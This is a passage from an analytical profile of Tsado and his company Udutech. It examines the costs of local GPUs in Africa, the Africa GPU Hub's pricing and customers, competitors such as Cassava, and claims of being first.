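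Even $16 is high for a single chip. The $33 hourly rate may be the price of a machine with eight A100s, since cloud companies often rent them in groups of that size. In that case, each chip would cost about $4 an hour, and $1 million would rent roughly 243,000 chip-hours. If the local total counts single chips, local GPUs would provide only about 12 percent more chip-hours.

The local total is affordable if it counts single chips. Fifteen startups using one chip each for ten hours a day need 150 chip-hours daily, which seven chips could supply by running about 21 hours a day. Those seven chips would cost $280,000 at $40,000 each, the top price GSMA gives for NVIDIA's most powerful chips. If the total counts eight-chip machines, the startups would need 56 chips, and the budget would allow less than $18,000 for each, even if none of it were set aside to run them.

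Tsado and Lee did not say whether their $1 million covered power, cooling and staff. TechCabal puts these at 20 to 30 percent a year. If that is a percentage of the purchase price, five years of operation would add 100 to 150 percent to the cost of the hardware, and a donor with $1 million could spend only $400,000 to $500,000 on equipment. That would still buy seven chips, though servers and import taxes would use up part of the remainder. It could buy 56 chips only if each cost less than $9,000.

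The comparison also depends on startups using the local GPUs for ten hours every day until about 2029, even as the chips age. The idle equipment that Tsado and Miller described makes this doubtful. If startups used the chips for five hours a day, the original advantage would halve to 3.75 times.

Local GPUs probably save money when people use them heavily, but the article's figures don't establish a 7.5-fold saving, which would mean a cost per hour about 87 percent lower. One customer of the Africa GPU Hub, Tsado's later attempt to supply local GPUs, reported paying about 30 percent less than for the alternatives it considered, according to AfricaNewsAnalysis' *How a former Nvidia employee is ensuring Africa has access to AI* (2026). The two percentages are not strictly comparable because a rental price includes the supplier's other costs and any profit. The customer also avoided a wait of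 several weeks for cloud GPUs, which supports the earlier article's complaint about queues.

Tsado and Lee proposed a much larger trial, in which $15 million of GPUs across several African regions would serve about 100 startups or research teams for several years. At the rate in their $1 million example, that sum would support 225 startups. They did not explain the lower number, which may allow for larger projects or for running costs that the example left out. They hoped the results would persuade private investors to pay for more, and they asked the AI Hub and Italy to help find the money.

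## Udutech and current roles, 2025 to December 2026

Tsado launched Udutech in February 2025 to supply GPUs in Africa, according to Onyango. Three months earlier, he and Lee had asked donors to pay for GPUs there. Its main product is the Africa GPU Hub, a platform where customers rent GPUs over the internet. By late 2026 the company was using the name AGH Cloud and hoped to serve the Caribbean and Asia as well as Africa, according to AfricaNewsAnalysis.

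Onyango says Udutech had activated the hub by June 2025, while TechCabal reported a launch in August. The first users may have had access in June, before a public launch in August, but Udutech has not explained the difference.

### How the hub works

Udutech connects its servers in Lagos to groups of GPUs elsewhere in Africa "and beyond", as TechCabal put it. Its software makes these machines available as a single pool. Developers rent from the pool by the hour, as they would from any cloud company, and share the cost of electricity, cooling and staff.

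Because the pool extends beyond Africa, a customer in Lagos could be renting a chip on another continent, which matters to anyone who must keep data in Nigeria. At least one customer, described below, got GPUs hosted in the country.

Udutech also builds small GPU systems for others to own. Each costs less than $150,000, and a buyer can combine several. Tsado told Onyango that banks and well-funded startups were interested in setting up shared hubs, and that charities were subsidising access for universities and new projects. He said demand was growing fastest in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya, Ghana and Uganda, but named no buyers.

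Tsado's long-term goal is a GPU in every African village, connected by Udutech's software. He gave the example of a sick old woman who now travels ten hours to see a doctor. With a "GPU box" nearby, a local pharmacist could use a phone to look up what to do.

The pharmacist would be using a finished model, which takes far less computing power than training one. A phone with a good connection could reach the same model in a distant data centre, so the local box would help most where the connection is poor or patient records must stay nearby. Cost is another obstacle, since boxes for 1,000 villages would cost $150 million at $150,000 each.

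### What a dollar an hour buys

TechCabal reported that the hub's rental price was less than $1 an hour but did not name the chips, so it is hard to tell whether the price is low.

AWS, Amazon's cloud division, rents out a machine in Cape Town with one T4, an older NVIDIA chip meant mainly for running finished models. RunsOn, which tracks AWS prices, lists it at about $0.70 an hour, or $0.28 for spare capacity. Spheron's *GPU Cloud Providers in Africa 2026* (2026) lists the company's own price for an H100, a much more powerful chip used to train large models, at $2.65 an hour in November 2026, though Spheron's machines are outside Africa. A price just under $1 an hour would be ordinary for a T4 and extremely cheap for an H100, so Udutech's price probably buys an older or smaller chip, unless donors cover some of the cost.

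At that price, one of Udutech's own systems would also take years to pay off. Suppose a $150,000 system holds eight GPUs and customers rent all of them around the clock at $1 an hour each. It would earn about $70,000 a year. Annual running costs would take $30,000 to $45,000 of that, based on the 20 to 30 percent of purchase price that TechCabal reported for GPU operators. The owner would need roughly four to six years to recover the purchase price, and the chips would be old by then. If customers used the system half the time, the income would barely cover the running costs or fall short of them.

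TechCabal also reported that a company can recover the cost of a few GPUs within a year if it uses them to build AI products for millions of people. Building such products can earn far more than renting out the chips.

### Donated GPUs and commercial work

Udutech is the commercial side of Tsado's work. Its stated aim is to help at least ten Nigerian companies, which it calls "AI Primes", grow to more than a million users each. Alliance4AI, the nonprofit, arranges free or subsidised GPUs for students and innovation centres. TechCabal reported that Alliance4AI had "mobilised" about $8 million worth of GPUs through charitable partners.

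That sum would pay for at least 53 of Udutech's small systems. However, "mobilised" could cover promises as well as equipment already in use, and TechCabal did not name the donors or give the number of chips.

The line between the two organisations is also unclear. Tsado leads both, and a donor who gives GPUs through Alliance4AI may need a company such as Udutech to install and run them. Part of the gift would then become income for Tsado's business, which would not be improper if the donor knew. Tsado has not said publicly who owns the donated chips or whether Udutech earns anything from them.

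### Investors and institutional backing

Launch Africa invested in Udutech at the seed stage, but its page about the investment doesn't include the amount or date. Launch Africa describes Udutech as "cash-flow positive", meaning it takes in more cash than it spends. This could be true even if Udutech's cheap rentals lose money, since it may also be paid to install systems for large institutions. Udutech has not published accounts that would settle this.

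The same page says Udutech has deployed GPUs for the World Bank, the Gates Foundation and several national governments. Udutech probably wrote this itself, since the sentence begins with "We". The claim includes no places, dates or numbers of chips. The World Bank's *Global DPI Summit 2025* (2025) announced a pilot to connect African innovators with computing power, local data and funding. The pilot could use such equipment, which makes the claim plausible, but no confirmation from the World Bank, the Gates Foundation or a government has appeared yet.

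TechCabal says the AI Hub for Sustainable Development selected Udutech for its AI Infrastructure Builder Programme. Italy and UNDP run the hub, which Tsado and Lee had asked for help in 2024. UNDP's *G7-Endorsed AI Hub for Sustainable Development Launches in Rome* (2025) announced the programme on 20 June 2025. It named the governments of Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana and Kenya and the African Development Bank among the main partners, but not Udutech. This doesn't contradict TechCabal, because the main partners back the programme, while selected companies take part in it.

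The programme introduces African companies that build computing infrastructure to governments, businesses and possible lenders, according to the Embassy of Italy in Nairobi. Selection therefore gave Udutech useful contacts but not necessarily funding. Separately, Alliance4AI co-led a report on Africa's shortage of computing power, which put the investment gap at $30 billion.

So far the AI Hub has relied heavily on computers owned by others. UNDP's *Africa's AI Builders Go Global* says the first 130 startups it supported used Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer, and cloud services from Microsoft and Amazon. By late 2026 the hub reported 1.5 million GPU hours, about what 170 GPUs provide in a year of continuous use. This helps startups, but is closer to the cloud credits that Tsado and Lee considered second best than to the African GPUs they wanted donors to buy.

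### The AI BRIDGE project

The best-documented user of AGH Cloud is AI BRIDGE, a project to reduce gender bias in the data used to build AI for African languages. AfriLabs, a network of African innovation centres, runs the project. The team needed GPUs to train a model, but using international cloud companies meant waiting several weeks, paying in foreign currency and facing doubts about sending data out of Nigeria. It instead rented GPUs hosted in Nigeria through AGH Cloud.

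AfricaNewsAnalysis reported that the GPU time for the training task fell from 30 days to 18 hours. That is 40 times faster, not counting time spent waiting for a machine. AfricaNewsAnalysis did not name the hardware used for either figure or say whether the 30 days was an actual run or an estimate.

A GPU works at the same speed in Lagos as in London, so moving the job to Nigeria can't explain the gain. The team must have had more chips, faster chips or more efficient software. Going from one old GPU to eight newer ones, each five times as fast, would be enough. The result shows that AGH Cloud supplied a machine suited to the job, but not that the platform is faster than its competitors.

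The team also said it paid about 30 percent less than the alternatives it had considered, but it did not identify those suppliers or publish their prices. The saving and the 30 days probably come from different comparisons. If an alternative would have taken the full 30 days and AGH Cloud's total bill was 30 percent lower, AGH Cloud's hourly rate would have been about 28 times the alternative's, which would make sense only for a much larger machine.

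Keeping the data in Nigeria may have mattered as much to the team as the lower price, though Nigerian law does not always require it. Launch Africa says data laws prevent governments and banks from simply sending sensitive work to foreign clouds. Spheron reads the law more loosely, pointing out that organisations can send personal data abroad if they have approved safeguards, such as certain contract terms. Each has a commercial interest in its reading, since Launch Africa has invested in local GPUs and Spheron rents out foreign ones. Local hosting probably saves most customers legal work and worry, and a bank or ministry with stricter rules may have no other choice.

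In 2026 AI BRIDGE won recognition at the Digital@UNGA Awards for its work on bias, not for the platform it used. Two UN agencies organise the awards, which drew more than 1,500 entries.

### Small systems and Cassava's data centres

Cassava Technologies, founded by the Zimbabwean billionaire Strive Masiyiwa, is building large GPU data centres in Africa with NVIDIA's support. Tsado told Onyango that Cassava was following the American strategy of "a few huge supercomputers", whereas Udutech wanted small systems in many places.

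Cassava operates on a much larger scale than Udutech. Bannier (2026), in *Cassava maps path to 40,000 GPUs*, reported that Cassava had more than 2,000 GPUs in Cape Town in November 2026 and hoped to have 40,000 across Africa by 2030. Popa (2026), in *Cassava reportedly seeks up to $1bn for Nvidia chips for African AI*, cited a Bloomberg report that the company was trying to raise as much as $1 billion, mostly for chips. Udutech has not published how many GPUs it runs. Launch Africa lists it as active in six countries, but that could mean a single customer in some of them.

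Cassava's plans give a rough idea of how much electricity a small system needs. A manager in the group told a conference that 40,000 GPUs would need more than 100 megawatts, or more than 2.5 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment. At that rate, a system with eight GPUs would need about 20 kilowatts, though less powerful chips would need less. Twenty kilowatts is far below Tsado's upper limit of one megawatt, but still a lot for a village with a weak electricity supply.

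When engineers train a large model on hundreds of GPUs, the chips must exchange results after almost every step, so they need very fast connections and usually sit in the same building. GPUs spread across many towns would spend most of their time on such a job waiting for data from one another, but they can handle many separate jobs well, such as training small models or answering questions with finished ones.

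"The African AI we're building is about access, not super intelligence," Tsado told Onyango, adding that Africa already had enough energy for small systems. But in a CNN story about Cassava's plan, republished by Egypt Independent, he said the lack of big GPU clusters in Africa was holding innovators back. He has also proposed using Udutech's software to help such clusters reach more users.

Cassava's Cape Town site is already full, which supports Tsado's view that demand exists. But according to Spheron, the GPUs there were committed to large organisations in mid-2026, and a developer could not log in and rent one. ITWeb Brainstorm reported that Cassava had not announced its prices by December 2025. Students and small startups may therefore still need a service like Udutech's, even as the large data centres grow.

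### Claims to be first

Onyango and TechCabal both call the Africa GPU Hub the "first live indigenous platform" for renting GPUs. Launch Africa goes further, calling Udutech "Africa's only live GPU cloud with real institutional traction today". Several other services complicate these claims:

- **AWS:** AWS (2020) began renting out NVIDIA T4s from Cape Town in August 2020, almost five years before the hub opened.
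- **ST Digital:** This African cloud company announced a GPU service in Cameroon and Côte d'Ivoire on 12 February 2025, to start between April and June, according to ITWeb Africa's *ST Digital launches AI hosting solution in Cameroon, Cote d'Ivoire* (2025).
- **Yamify:** The Congolese startup was testing GPU clusters in African data centres with a limited group of users by August 2025, according to Daba Finance's *Yamify Raises $100K to Launch AI Cloud Service for African Developers* (2025).
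- **Atlancis:** Dawan Africa (2025) reported in November 2025 that this Kenyan company had opened East and Central Africa's first GPU-powered AI hub.
- **Cassava:** The company claimed a first of its own that month, in TechAfrica News' *Cassava Technologies Launches Africa’s First GPU-as-a-Service, Strengthening AI Sovereignty* (2025).
- **HostAfrica:** HostAfrica (2026) announced GPU rental from South Africa, priced in rand, in March 2026.

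The hub was not the first place to rent a GPU in Africa. Limiting the claim to "indigenous" providers excludes AWS but not ST Digital. If ST Digital started on time, it opened in the same three months as the hub, and either could have been first. The dates show only that Udutech was one of the first African-focused companies to offer the service.

Launch Africa's claim is weaker because Udutech is not alone in having institutional customers. Cassava had a full data centre by November 2026, and the Rockefeller Foundation has announced a project that uses Cassava's GPUs. Tech In Africa's *Yamify Secures Fresh Funding to Build Africa’s AI Infrastructure* reported that Launch Africa has also invested in Yamify.

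Cassava's plans were public by 26 March 2025, when Nanyang Technological University's *Nvidia and Zimbabwean billionaire to boost African AI capacity* (2025) described them. Udutech had launched a month earlier, but the hub did not open until June. Onyango's profile also implies, incorrectly, that Cassava revealed its plans after the hub opened.

Tsado's writing may also have influenced the market. When ST Digital's managing director presented the company's service, he used the comparison of 30 minutes with six days that Tsado and Lee had published three months earlier.

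### Local ownership and NVIDIA's chips

Tsado often compares GPUs to oil refineries. Nigeria exported crude oil for decades without enough refineries of its own, and he told TechCabal that Africa should not repeat that mistake with data. He wants African countries to have AI sovereignty, the ability to run AI on computers and data they control.

Owning the machines would give them some of that control. A foreign cloud company could not close the account or move the data, local courts would have authority over the site, and local engineers would learn to run it. Customers could pay in their own currency, although the operator would still have to buy the chips in dollars.

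NVIDIA dominates the market for GPUs, and either the company or the American government can restrict who gets them. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers* reported on 30 November 2026 that NVIDIA would require cloud companies outside the United States to prove where their data-centre GPUs are. Udutech would have to comply if it rents out such chips and counts as a non-American company.

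The refinery comparison understates this dependence. A refinery can run for decades with repairs, but a GPU falls behind newer models within a few years, so an African owner would have to keep buying from the same foreign supplier.

Udutech has responded by partnering with Chipmango, a startup that trains Nigerian engineers to design chips. The two companies hope that Udutech will be able to buy locally designed AI chips between 2028 and 2030. That is an ambitious goal, given that Google had spent more than $5 billion on alternatives to NVIDIA's chips, according to TechCabal. A Nigerian chip would also have to be manufactured abroad, most likely in Taiwan or South Korea, and would need software that lets developers move their programs to it. For the next few years, the partnership is more likely to produce trained engineers than a replacement for NVIDIA's chips.

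### Positions in late 2026

Only Tsado's position at Udutech has a source from late 2026. The sources for his other roles are from 2025 or undated, so he may have left some of them since.

- **Udutech:** Founder, according to AfricaNewsAnalysis on 4 December 2026. Its photograph shows him demonstrating a GPU in Lagos on 27 October.
- **Alliance4AI:** Executive director, according to his 2025 fellowship entry at the African Leadership Institute.
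- **Ahura AI:** Co-founder and chief operating officer of the workplace-training company, according to the same entry. The 2026 coverage of Udutech does not mention Ahura, so it is uncertain whether he still works there.
- **Archbishop Tutu Leadership Fellowship:** Fellow in the 2025 class. The institute chooses 20 to 25 people from across Africa each year.
- **International Strategy Forum:** Listed for 2025 in the institute's entry. Like the Tutu fellowship, it is an award tied to that year and not a continuing job.
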